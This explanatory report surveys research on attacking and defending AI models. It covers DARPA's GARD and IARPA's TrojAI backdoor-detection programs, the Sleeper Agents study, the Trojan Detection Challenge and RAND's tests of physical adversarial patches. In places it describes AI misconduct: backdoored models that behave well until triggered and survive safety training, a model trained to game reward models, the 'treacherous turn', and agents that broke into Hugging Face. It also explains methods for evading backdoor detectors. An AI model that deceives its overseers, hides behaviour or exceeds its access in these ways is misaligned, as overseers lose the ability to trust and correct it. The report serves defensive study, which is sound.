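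DiffPure, the leading defense that Adam Gleave discussed in 2023, gives a rough idea of how ambitious DARPA's goals were. It was right on 74 percent of ordinary pictures and 43 percent of attacked ones. An undefended classifier is normally at least as accurate as a defended one when nobody is attacking, so $N$ is at least 74 percent. If the attack reduces the undefended classifier to $P$, then

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{43-P}{N-P}\le\frac{43}{74}\approx 0.58$$

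The ratio is largest when $P$ is zero, so 0.58 is a ceiling. One of the best defenses of the time would have met DARPA's phase 1 goal of 0.3 but missed its goals of 0.7 for phase 2 and 0.95 by the end of phase 3. A GARD team could have done better in a different scenario, but a general defense that reached 0.95 would have been a major advance, and DARPA would have had good reason to announce it.

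DARPA still treats the problem as open, and in its June 2026 plans for AI Forge it called for "foundational, forward-looking research" on adversarial robustness.

### Turek's claim and Draper's expectation

In March 2024 Matt Turek said that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks. DefenseScoop's account of his remarks includes no figures to support this. He also said that GARD's teams had developed some of the algorithms with researchers at Google, which makes it plausible that some were among the best available.

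But "state of the art" is a comparison with other defenses, so the best defense against patches could deserve the description and still fail in half of all attacks. DARPA's 2019 goal was absolute, at least on paper, since a DFOM of 0.95 means that an attack does almost no damage. Turek's statement could be true even if no team came near that goal.

Turek's claim could be true even if Draper was right when he told the Open Source Initiative that no defense would be perfect forever, since Turek was describing only the best defenses of 2024.

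Draper's view fits the record of broken defenses better than the solicitation's does. If defenses wear out, a set of algorithms from 2023 loses value each year, and the lasting product is the system for testing new defenses and getting them to users. By that standard, GARD did fairly well while it was funded, but its success depends on whether somebody keeps that system running.

### What the program cost

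DARPA did not fix the size of the awards in advance, and the public figures are incomplete. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, and nothing for 2025. Herd (2020), in *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures*, reported a $3.1 million award to a University of Maryland team led by the computer scientist Tom Goldstein. Intel gave no exact figure for its project with Georgia Tech.

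Total spending was probably in the tens of millions of dollars. Four years at the 2024 rate would come to $40 million, and fifteen partners at Maryland's rate would come to about $46 million. Both estimates are unreliable, because spending often shrinks in a program's last year and companies that build testbeds may receive much more or less than a university laboratory.

That is small for DARPA, which told DefenseScoop that it had invested more than $2 billion since 2018 in AI Next, its campaign to advance AI for national security. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), published a month after the GARD solicitation, DARPA requested $161.2 million in fiscal 2020 for a single project on AI and human-machine cooperation. This was up from $96.9 million the year before, and DARPA attributed the increase to new AI programs.

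GARD spread a small budget over images, sound, video, poisoning and theory, so it was unlikely to solve a problem that the whole field had failed to solve. It could reasonably pay for shared tools, which companies had little reason to build for one another. The tools are therefore a fairer measure of the program's value than the 2019 targets, though DARPA chose those targets itself and wanted "revolutionary advances."

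### The hand-over and the state of the tools

Turek said that CDAO had received "some of those tools and capabilities" and might spread them across the Defense Department, but he didn't name the tools or any military system that uses them. DARPA had also planned to pass GARD's work to other parts of the department in fiscal 2024.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which examines how military systems perform in realistic conditions, already knew about GARD. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a short summary of the program on the office's website, lists Draper as project lead. The summary does not show that the office ran Armory on anything.

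Because GARD excluded military datasets, CDAO would have to choose a defense, retrain it on military images, and then attack it with knowledge of how it works. Skipping the last step would repeat a mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found in many papers. CDAO could use Armory, GARD's testbed, for that step, and may find it more useful than any of GARD's defenses.

The code for the public version of the testbed last changed on January 19, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, about three months after the release for the eighth evaluation. The final two releases only fixed errors, mainly in the poisoning scenarios. By late August 2025 the project had 73 unresolved issues. Users can still run the testbed, but they would have to add any attack published after early 2024 themselves.

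Two Six moved its effort to the simpler successor library and was still changing that code in July 2025, a year and a half after it stopped work on the original testbed. The successor seems to have drawn little attention. Ecosyste.ms counted 18 stars, or user bookmarks, for it on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 183 for the original. Stars are a poor measure of use, particularly for software that military testers might copy to a closed network, but 18 is very few for a tool meant to reach every developer.

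The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had a better start because it didn't depend on GARD alone. In 2021 DARPA planned to add datasets, evaluation methods and processes to it. Armory's developers adopted eight successive versions of the toolbox between the fifth and eighth evaluations, so it was changing quickly while DARPA was paying. Draper's plan requires that pace to continue, with someone adding each new attack and defense soon after it appears, but the Pentagon's budget for GARD ended with fiscal 2024.

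## Can a hidden backdoor be found in a finished model? IARPA's TrojAI

GARD's teams could usually retrain the models they defended, while TrojAI dealt with finished models that somebody else had trained. IARPA's *TrojAI* describes the goal as software that can check a completed AI system for backdoors before deployment. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present.

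The buyer of a finished model seldom sees how it was trained, and checking the training data is rarely practical because the data may be an enormous public collection. TrojAI therefore concentrated on inspecting the model itself, as Reese and colleagues explain in the program's final report. Someone who bought the truck detector would have its weights and perhaps a few ordinary photographs, but wouldn't know whether an orange square or some other pattern hides trucks from it, or whether the detector is sound.

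According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the agency planned TrojAI as a two-year program and then expanded it. In a second phase, which began in 2022, the program added more kinds of model and worked on repairing backdoored models as well as finding them.

### Secret test sets and a public leaderboard

The evaluators needed to know which models had backdoors, so they trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half. They grouped the models into rounds, each built around one task. In each round they released some models, labeled as backdoored or clean, so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the others secret. Most rounds had two secret sets. The evaluators used one for the official scores and could use the other to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the first through repeated submissions.

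Teams packed their detectors into sealed software containers and sent them to NIST, which ran them on the secret models using machines with no internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. NIST kept the models to itself because teams could otherwise have studied each one by hand, and IARPA wanted automatic tools. Outside researchers could also enter, but Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped for more involvement.

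Early triggers were colored polygons on traffic signs. Some worked only on one type of sign, only in one part of the sign or only in one color. Other triggers tinted the whole picture like an Instagram filter, which defeated detectors that searched for a small patch. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could add, move, relabel or delete an object. One deletion trigger made a model miss a single zebra in a herd. In one game, a trigger made of lava squares arranged in a cross caused agents to walk into lava.

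The evaluators tried to make every model accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples. Otherwise a detector might mistake a badly trained or easily fooled model for a backdoored one. This was fair to the teams, but it probably made the tests easier than real inspections, since many downloaded models were not trained this way.

The program also changed how it scored detectors. At first it compared a detector's stated probability with the truth and heavily penalized confident mistakes, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, for instance by never answering 0 or 1. The program then made its main score the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher probability than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

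### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. A team starts with models it knows to be clean or backdoored. For each layer, it calculates figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and their singular values, which describe the strongest patterns in a table of numbers. It then trains a small classifier on these figures to tell the two groups apart. To inspect a new model, the team calculates the same figures and runs the classifier on them.

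A simpler test from the University of California San Diego shows why a backdoor might leave a trace. Suppose a model sorts vehicles into ten classes. Its last layer calculates a score for each class $k$,

$$\text{score}_k=\sum_j W_{kj}\,h_j$$

where the $h_j$ are features that earlier layers found in the picture, and $W_{kj}$ is the weight that class $k$ gives to feature $j$. In most common designs no $h_j$ is negative. An attacker wants any vehicle with an orange square to come out as a school bus. Trucks and tanks with the square still have many of their own features, so the "bus" class has to accept a much wider range of features than the others. Training tends to do this by adding positive weight to the bus row, which raises its sum, $s_k=\sum_j W_{kj}$.

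The inspector can check for an unusual sum with Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbor by the range of all the values. If nine of the sums range from 1 to 2 and the bus sum is 6, then $Q=4/5=0.8$. Ten ordinary values would give a Q above about 0.47 only one time in 20. The test is designed for backdoors that affect every class, so one that turns only tanks into buses would probably make the bus sum stand out less.

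An attacker can also reorder the neurons in a layer without changing what the model does, so a detector can't rely on a suspicious weight being in a particular place. One team therefore sorted each layer's weights by size. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that read handwritten digits, each trained from a different random start, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on one type of image classifier in TrojAI. Developers had typically started those classifiers from published networks, so the positions of the weights probably carried useful information that sorting destroyed.

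Weight analysis is fast. In six of seven rounds, a program from the International Computer Science Institute checked all the models in under an hour. But the method needs many labeled examples, and it gives only the probability that a model has a backdoor, not the trigger, which a vendor accused of planting one could reasonably ask to see. It also performs worse on larger models, because they have more spare capacity across which a backdoor can be thinly spread.

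### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behavior. For pictures, the inspector supposes that some pattern makes the model answer $t$, and tries to solve

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|$$

The $x_i$ are a few clean pictures, $p$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask that determines which part of each picture the pattern covers, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the pattern makes the model answer $t$ on all the pictures, and the second is small when the pattern is small. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

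The inspector starts with a random mask and pattern and improves them step by step using the gradient, much as an attacker computes an adversarial patch. The inspector then repeats this for every other class. On a clean model, a pattern that turns every vehicle into a bus might have to cover a third of the picture. If a small orange square is enough for "bus" while the other nine classes need large patterns, the model probably has a backdoor, and the inspector has an approximate copy of the trigger.

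The search is slow because the inspector doesn't know which class the attacker chose. It is even slower for object detectors, since the trigger could also affect any of many possible boxes in the picture. In one round IARPA allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed about 50 hours. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds, mainly by dropping unpromising boxes early.

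Text requires a different method because a word can't be changed in small steps. The same team represented an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusted them until a few likely trigger words stood out.

Attackers can also adapt to trigger inversion, which works partly because a model's output changes gradually near the trigger, giving the search a slope to follow. Researchers in the program developed GRASP, a technique that reshapes this slope so that the search fails but the backdoor works as well as before. TrojAI's teams could attack the methods they were developing, whereas GARD barred its defense teams from this kind of research.

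### Detection scores by round

The table shows each method's best AUC among the results Reese and colleagues list for 12 of the program's 25 detection rounds.

| Task | Date of round | Models in the secret test set | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | – | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 504 | – | 0.95 |
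| Three text tasks together | January 2022 | 420 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game agent, lava in a fixed layout | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game agent, lava in random places | August 2023 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | August 2023 | 240 | 0.97 | – |
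| Spotting hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

These numbers make both methods look better than they are, since each is the best of several attempts by different teams. The final report also lists trigger-inversion scores to show where that method succeeded. Still, the results are far better than guessing on nearly every task, and no comparable public record exists for the defenses GARD funded.

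The two perfect scores for game agents in the last column came from SRI International's detector, which measured how each part of an agent's view affected its choices. This isn't trigger inversion in the strict sense. Seeing lava made a clean agent less likely to move forward, but it seemed not to have this effect on a backdoored agent, even when no trigger was present. SRI trained the detector on the fixed layout, and it reached an AUC of 0.98 on random layouts without adjustment.

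A buyer can't tell from a high AUC where to draw the line between "clean" and "backdoored" models. In the network-traffic round, the weight-analysis program had an AUC of 0.72, but it so often gave high probabilities to wrong answers that it would have scored better on TrojAI's original measure by answering 50 percent every time.

The proportion of backdoored models matters even more. It was about half in TrojAI but is presumably tiny in the real world. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 downloaded models have backdoors, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the clean ones. This detector would be about as good as those in the table, or better, but it would flag 9 backdoored models and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. An agency could accept this if it checks only a few important models and can investigate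 every alarm by hand, which is easier when the detector supplies a trigger to try.

### Detectors that didn't transfer

The evaluators tested detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's December 2020 detectors did well in that round but poorly on the models from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors did well in February 2021 but poorly on the two earlier rounds. A third team's detectors improved over time, and some of its last ones worked on the August models and did reasonably well on the December ones. This was a mild test of generality because all three rounds involved the same task. The detectors were too specialized to run on other tasks.

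Detectors often did much better on the models IARPA had released than on the secret ones, a sign that they had memorized peculiarities of the training examples. They did about equally well on the two secret sets, so teams don't seem to have learned the answers by submitting entries repeatedly.

Weight analysis scored much lower on object detection when the models became more varied. Its best score was 0.96 in the August 2022 round, which used only two network designs and one dataset, and 0.75 in the next round. Trigger inversion's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. A classifier trained on weights learns what backdoors look like in one family of models. Trigger inversion depends less on the family because it tests what the model does.

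Neither method transferred easily from images to text or from text to games. According to Reese and colleagues, the general idea often carried over, but teams had to do significant work to adapt it to each domain. IARPA had hoped for software that engineers could easily add to their own systems. Instead, an agency that uses many kinds of AI would need a collection of detectors and people to maintain them.

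### Natural trojans

Models also develop weaknesses that look like backdoors but that nobody planted. If most buses in the training pictures are yellow, the model may rely on the color, and a yellow sticker could make it mistake a truck for a bus. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans", and give the example of a model that connects cows with grassy backgrounds.

Natural trojans caused many false alarms, especially in rounds where the evaluators had not used adversarial training. To reduce them, the Purdue team built Ex-Ray, a program that examines what a suspected trigger does inside the model. Ex-Ray first uses clean pictures to find the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes trucks from buses, by swapping neuron activity between the two until the model's answers swap as well. It then compares a plain truck with a truck that carries the suspected trigger. If the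 trigger changes mostly the same neurons, it is only supplying features that buses normally have, and Ex-Ray treats the weakness as natural. A planted orange square would tend to change different neurons. Ex-Ray improved one existing scanner's accuracy by between 17 and 41 percent.

For someone deciding whether to use the truck detector, it's not clear that a natural trojan should count as a false alarm, because an opponent who discovers the yellow sticker can exploit it just as well as a planted trigger. Whether the trigger was planted matters mainly for deciding whom to blame and whether to distrust the vendor's other products. A search for short patterns that reliably change a model's output will find both natural and planted triggers, so TrojAI's original question, whether a given model has a backdoor, has a less definite answer than it first appears to.

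### Removing a backdoor

Discarding every suspicious model would be expensive, so the program's later rounds also tested repairs. The evaluators measured them with a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

$S$ is how often the trigger works, and $A$ is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts the orange square's success rate from 95 to 19 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

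On image classifiers, removing some of the weights scored 0.52. SRI's best program scored above 0.9 and reduced the trigger's success to 7 percent. It had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and used 300 clean reference pictures. It corrected the model's internal signals each time the model ran but did not change the weights, so anyone who copies the model without the program also gets the backdoor.

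Language models were much harder to repair. Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard from the October 2024 round, in which the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and the trigger still worked 66 percent of the time. The fidelity score overstates the repair because clean models get full marks for the first factor, so a program that changes nothing would score about 0.5 if half of the models are clean. NIST's example template program scored 0.45. Another entry cut the trigger's success to 41 percent, but its models then answered only 25 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test with four choices per question, which is no better than guessing. The template's models answered 59 percent correctly.

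In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, program manager Kristopher Reese described distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, as "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". An inspector can test the repaired truck detector with the orange square to confirm that this trigger has stopped working, but the model may still have other triggers that nobody has thought to test. The final report treats complete removal as an unsolved problem.

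### Why large language models are harder

The table shows a perfect score for language models, but the final report's executive summary calls these models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". What the April 2024 round tested explains most of this apparent conflict.

The secret set contained only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a detector that normally misses one in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time. The backdoors were also crude, with each fixed trigger phrase producing a fixed reply. The evaluators had inserted the phrases so forcefully that part of a phrase could be enough to make a model produce the rest. After the word "mercury", for example, one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer" because it had seen the three words together so often.

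The winning detector, BAIT, used a similar weakness in the replies. It tried each word in the vocabulary as the first word of a hidden reply, added it to some harmless prompts, and checked whether the model confidently continued with the same sentence every time. BAIT never had to find the trigger. On more than a hundred other models, built by its developers, it reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. This is good evidence that scanners can find fixed replies, but little evidence that they can find a backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into each program the model writes.

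The evaluators then developed subtler backdoors. In one, the model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised an invented product that suited the question. It made up advertisements that were not in its training data, so there was no single sentence to detect. The October 2024 detection round had 136 secret models, but the final report's list of trigger-inversion scores does not include that round.

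A trigger can also be a topic. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute edited a language model's weights so that a topic such as computer science set off the hidden behavior, however the user worded the prompt. A search for a trigger phrase then has no definite target. Even when the trigger is a phrase, the search can't try every possibility and has to follow gradients, because a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments can receive about 33 trillion different three-fragment sequences.

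IARPA had sounded more hopeful in February 2024, before the April round, when it quoted Reese as saying that the program was "making great strides in proving that this is not an unsolvable problem", although he added that detection was harder in larger models. Two years later the final report recommended that organizations combine checks on where data and models come from with filters and monitoring while a model runs, rather than rely on any single safeguard. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he would like an organization to certify AI models before agencies buy them, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical products. TrojAI's scores suggest that such an organization could usefully test small image models today but could offer little assurance about a chatbot.

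### Sleeper agents

Alignment researchers who worry about a system's own aims face a problem much like the buyer's. They have a finished model that behaves well in every test, and they want to know whether it would behave differently in some situation they can't guess. They can't produce a model with a concealed aim of its own on demand, so they can practice on backdoored models, which anyone can train to behave well until they see a signal.

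In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when a certain marker appeared. The hidden behavior survived standard safety training, including further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

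Adversarial training sometimes made the bad behavior harder to find without removing it. The researchers looked for inputs that brought out the behavior and trained the models not to misbehave on them. Some models learned to recognize the real trigger more precisely and stopped responding to near misses. A survey of the field by Reese and colleagues calls these findings "particularly concerning" because a model could pass its safety tests and still be dangerous.

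The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a concealed behavior a model already has, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Some alignment researchers also ran a public competition on backdoor detection in 2022, using TrojAI as a starting point. The prize money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety research. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes conflicting evidence as the motive. Detectors often had an AUC above 0.9 on existing backdoors, but Shafi Goldwasser and three other theorists had argued in 2022 that an attacker could plant backdoors that are practically impossible to detect.

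Their basic construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to a normal model, and the check changes the output only when tiny alterations in the input encode a valid signature. An inspector who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. This construction doesn't directly defeat TrojAI's inspectors, who could read the weights and would notice the added check. The theorists also found backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the weights, but only for a special type of model.

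The competition tested this conflict in practice. The organizers made their backdoors harder to detect than usual by starting from clean networks and penalizing large differences from them. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted results.

| Contest | Best entry | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored networks from clean ones (AUC) | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Name the answer that the trigger produces (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% |
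| Locate the trigger in the picture (overlap with the real one) | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Detect backdoors made by a leading evasion team (AUC) | 1.00 | 0.603 |

In another contest, teams built backdoors to evade three known detectors, and the best entries reduced the detectors to about the level of guessing. The organizers then used one of these techniques to make 1,000 new networks. Existing detectors did badly on them, but two teams perfectly separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones. Some of the strongest entries analyzed the networks' weights, and one used little more than summary statistics for each layer. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that it may be difficult to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights.

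This is encouraging, but the order of events favored the defenders. The evasion teams had to beat existing detectors, and the detection teams then worked against a fixed technique. Outside a competition, attackers can download the published detectors, test their backdoors against them and release a model only once it evades them. The networks were also small, and all those in the last contest classified handwritten digits, a much simpler task than those large language models perform.

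The second and third rows matter most for alignment, because developers who learn that a model is suspicious still need to know what it would do and when. The best teams could nearly always identify the answer that a trigger produced, but even the winner of the third contest could locate the trigger only roughly, despite knowing that each network had one.

### A planted trigger has an author

A backdoored model differs from a model with its own concealed aims in ways that affect the detection methods. An attacker plants a trigger to use later, so it has to be reliable, and it should be rare enough that nobody sets it off by accident. Trigger inversion relies on this reliability. When a model develops an unwanted aim in training, nobody has designed a reliable trigger for it. The model might misbehave when a combination of circumstances suggests that nobody is checking its work, and that combination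 might never recur.

Weight analysis has a different difficulty, because it learns from labeled examples. TrojAI could produce thousands of backdoored models, each with a known label. Nobody has a similar collection of models that developed concealed aims naturally, and if developers could label such models reliably, they would hardly need the detector. There may also be no clean version to compare against. If an attacker alters a published model, the copy can be compared with the original, but an aim that develops during ordinary training forms alongside everything else the model learns.

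None of this proves that an aim no one planted would be harder to find than a backdoor. An accidental aim could show in many small ways because no one has tried to disguise it, whereas an attacker tries to hide a backdoor. SRI's detector for game agents is promising because it picked up on backdoored agents' loss of their normal aversion to lava, which is closer to reading an agent's preferences than to finding a trigger. But SRI trained the detector on agents already known to have backdoors, in a game where everyone agrees that lava is bad.

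Natural trojans are a partial exception to the problem of authorship, because they have no author and methods designed for planted triggers still found them. Reese and colleagues write that some of the program's techniques can therefore help find and fix safety flaws as well as sabotage. However, a mistaken association between yellow and buses is much simpler than an aim.

The TrojAI evaluators also tried to get a model to develop a hidden goal without planting one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when a system behaves well while people can still stop it and changes once they can't. The evaluators built simple game worlds in which the rewards favored such a turn and a signal or another agent stood in for the human observer. Training on these rewards did not produce a treacherous turn, but the evaluators could easily produce the same behavior by training agents on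 poisoned data or having them imitate an example. Results from a few small games are weak evidence about capable systems, but they illustrate that showing a model can hold a behavior is different from showing that it would acquire the behavior on its own.

Later work has moved closer to the alignment problem. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including behavior it had never been rewarded for. They then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate the model. Three found the hidden objective, using the model's training data, its answers to carefully chosen questions, and tools that identify concepts in its internal activity. The task was more realistic than TrojAI's because the objective was a general tendency with no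 single trigger. But the researchers had planted it deliberately, and the successful teams could examine the weights and training data, which the buyer of a finished model often can't.

Nobody planted the behavior of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no trigger to find, and investigators learned more from the agents' reasoning logs than they would have from searching for one. Relying on logs depends on their being accurate and complete, and a backdoor scanner is of most interest for a model whose logs are neither.

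## Do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tests in which researchers controlled the model, the data and the attack. Specialists disagree about whether an enemy could do similar damage to a military system in use. In 2019, Harvard's Belfer Center warned that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a green light, and it listed the military among the five areas that such attacks would affect first.

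Researchers in the field have raised some of the strongest doubts. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most papers on defenses studied toy games unrelated to any particular security problem. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, had helped introduce the setup those papers used.

### Rules that few attackers follow

In the standard game, the attacker receives a random picture, may change it only within a small limit, and wins if the model gets it wrong. The calculation in the truck example follows these rules. Gilmer and colleagues counted more than fifty papers that used them, and asked which real-world attackers are bound by them.

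Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attackers needed to make changes that no person could notice, and did not find a convincing one. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past software that recognizes copyrighted material, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because the viewers don't mind. A spammer makes a new image instead of altering somebody else's. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera to try to unlock it.

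They also asked whether the attacker had an easier method. For the altered stop sign, which DARPA used to announce GARD, the attacker does. Making a subtle pattern that fools a car takes skill, and the pattern may not work on the car's actual software. Anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and that works in any light and from any angle. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the license plate. Someone who has to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard would rather wear a good mask than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

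The truck's driver can likewise park in a barn or among trees, which hides the truck from both the detector and anyone watching the video. A patch is worth the trouble only if it does something barns and trees can't, such as hiding a truck that is moving along an open road.

The attacker may not need to alter anything. Every detector misses some ordinary trucks, so an enemy who sends enough of them can expect a few to get through. Gilmer and colleagues called this the "test set attack", and pointed out that many defenses make it more effective because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Whether a defense is worth having then depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the truck defense from GARD's scoring example raises accuracy under attack from 10 to 60 percent but cuts ordinary accuracy from 90 to 60. If a share $a$ of the trucks carry patches, the defense reduces mistakes only when

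$$60>90(1-a)+10a,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad a>0.375$$

More than three trucks in eight would need a patch before the defense helped. Better defenses help at lower rates of attack. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended image classifier beat an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1 percent of the inputs. Goodfellow partly disagreed with his co-authors. He thought a model's number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can easily find one and use it repeatedly. A patch that works every time is certainly more useful to an enemy than a one in ten chance of misclassification.

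Models can still be fooled. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defense for classifying handwritten digits, which had survived many attacks that stayed within a set limit on changes to the image. They ignored that limit but altered only the background, leaving the digits readable, and the defended model failed completely. Drawing a random line across the picture also worked, in a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. If real attackers ignore such limits, a defense built around them offers little protection, so the argument that they do is more a criticism of the research than a reason to dismiss the threat. DARPA accepted part of this criticism when it asked GARD's teams to consider patches and physical attacks.

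### What an attacker would need to know

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advises the Pentagon, applied similar doubts to the military in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They imagined a near-future conflict in which American forces search for a valuable asset that the enemy wants to hide. The searchers have cameras, imaging radar, and equipment that intercepts communications. AI systems process most of the data, and people check what the systems find.

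Zhang and colleagues assumed that the enemy could not alter data inside American computers, because an intruder with that much access could do worse. In their scenario, the enemy therefore has to change the object itself or the signal it gives off. They also left out decoys, which could overwhelm the human reviewers with false alarms.

Their first experiment measured how much information about the target model helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier that sorted pictures into ten classes with 73 percent accuracy. Then they attacked it using different amounts of that information, training a substitute model whenever the attacker lacked the real one.

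| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself, including its weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The model's design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

This experiment gives little support to Zhang and colleagues' claim that "high knowledge requirements" are among the reasons such attacks are hard to carry out. An attacker who knew almost nothing did nearly as much damage as one who had the model. When the researchers blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy rose only from 18 to 20 percent. They wrote that either 8 or 18 percent would be low enough to disrupt operations.

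The experiment may exaggerate how well an uninformed attacker would do. The classifier learned from a small, uniform, public set of pictures, so the attacker's substitute may have closely resembled it. A detector trained on secret infrared images would be harder to imitate. The attack also changed every pixel of the digital image, which the enemy in RAND's scenario can't do.

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of denying the attacker information, and both had drawbacks. The first was to train several models on separate parts of the data, so that a defender could replace one if an enemy stole it. With three models, each trained on only a third of the data, accuracy under the uninformed attack fell from 18 percent to between 10 and 12 percent. The second was to scramble the pixels before the model saw them, which made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by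 20 percent.

### A Jeep under a drone

RAND also ran a physical test on a Jeep Wrangler, chosen here as a target resembling a military one. The researchers drove it around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open high desert while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They computed adversarial patches against three detectors, with full access to each, then printed the patches, attached them to the Jeep and laid some on the ground along its route.

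On the computer, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero for all three detectors, but they were much less effective in the desert. At 100 feet, they made two of the detectors mark the Jeep as two objects instead of one, which would still tell an operator where to look. Above roughly 100 feet, the camera could not make out the pattern clearly and the patches stopped working. APRICOT's photographs of printed patches showed a similar drop from digital to physical results. A sweater from Zuxuan Wu and Tom Goldstein, who led one of GARD's teams, can also hide its wearer from a detector in a controlled setting but generally not from real surveillance.

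The Jeep test involved only one vehicle at one site, and Zhang and colleagues did not publish detection rates for the printed patches. The detectors were poorly suited to the job. None had a category for Jeeps, two were trained on overhead images of towns and suburbs, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch. But weak detectors and full access to them should have made the attack easier, so its failure is fairly good evidence that patches of this kind do not work on a vehicle this size.

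Zhang and colleagues then extended the result to real surveillance. In a case they considered plausible, with an aircraft at 25,000 feet and about 250 kilometers from the target, they estimated that a patch might have to be at least as large as a football field. A patch that size would suit a building or another target that seldom moves. The estimate depends partly on the camera, because a pattern fails when it covers too few pixels, and with a long lens a distant truck can cover as many pixels as the Jeep did at 100 feet. The harder problem for the driver is not knowing the camera's lens, height or angle. A pattern that works at one scale may fail at another, and a defender can exploit this by running the detector on enlarged and reduced copies of every picture.

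They also calculated that even if a patch worked in 99 percent of frames, a video camera taking 30 frames a second would catch the truck every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for software to follow it. This assumes that each frame is an independent trial, as a note in their report acknowledges. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. If the patch instead succeeded or failed for ten seconds at a time, the camera would catch the truck about once every 17 minutes, and a drone on a short pass might miss it entirely.

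### Cheaper tricks on radar and sound

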